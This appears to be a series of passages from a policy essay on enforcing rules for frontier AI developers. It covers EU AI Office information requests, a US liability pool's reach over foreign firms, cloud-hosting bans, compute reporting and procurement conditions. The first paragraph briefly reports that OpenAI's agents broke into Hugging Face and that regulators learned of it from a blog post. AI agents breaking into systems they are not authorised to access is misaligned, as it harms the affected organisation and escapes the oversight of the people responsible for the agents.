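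Enforcement of the EU AI Act's rules for model providers has only just begun. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. The office already clearly needed better information. Gao Ya (高雅, 2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

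An American pool would have more trouble binding a Chinese company such as Moonshot or DeepSeek. If the company had no offices, bank accounts or other property in the United States, a US court could order it to pay, but collecting the money would depend on a Chinese court, which is unlikely to help. Barring the company from the US market might make it give in if it had many American customers, but this would put less pressure on a company that gives its models away, because it has fewer sales to lose.

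A law could put some pressure on developers outside the pool by forbidding Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three largest cloud providers, to host those developers' models. The ban would have to come from a law because the three companies compete with those developers and could face a boycott claim if they agreed on it themselves. It would stop many ordinary businesses from using the models but would do less to stop criminals. Stored at one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight of the largest AI chips. Somebody who owned or rented such a server abroad wouldn't need an American cloud provider.

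Cloud providers might be more useful for finding developers than for excluding them. They know how many chips a customer rents and for how long, so they could report any customer whose use came close to 10²⁶ operations. This would identify a foreign company that trained in an American data centre, but not one that owned its chips.

Governments can also refuse to buy from non-members. OpenAI's June proposal would ban federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, and from buying products that relied on unevaluated models for sensitive work. Congress could add pool membership to those conditions. That would matter to Amazon, Microsoft or any start-up that hoped for government contracts, and perhaps to Mistral. It would matter much less to Chinese developers, which can expect little US government business.

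Lawmakers could require the pool to pay for harm by developers that none of these measures reaches, as if those developers were members, much as some governments run funds for people hit by uninsured drivers. Victims would be better protected, but members would have to pay for harm by companies they had no power to inspect, and outsiders would have even less reason to join.
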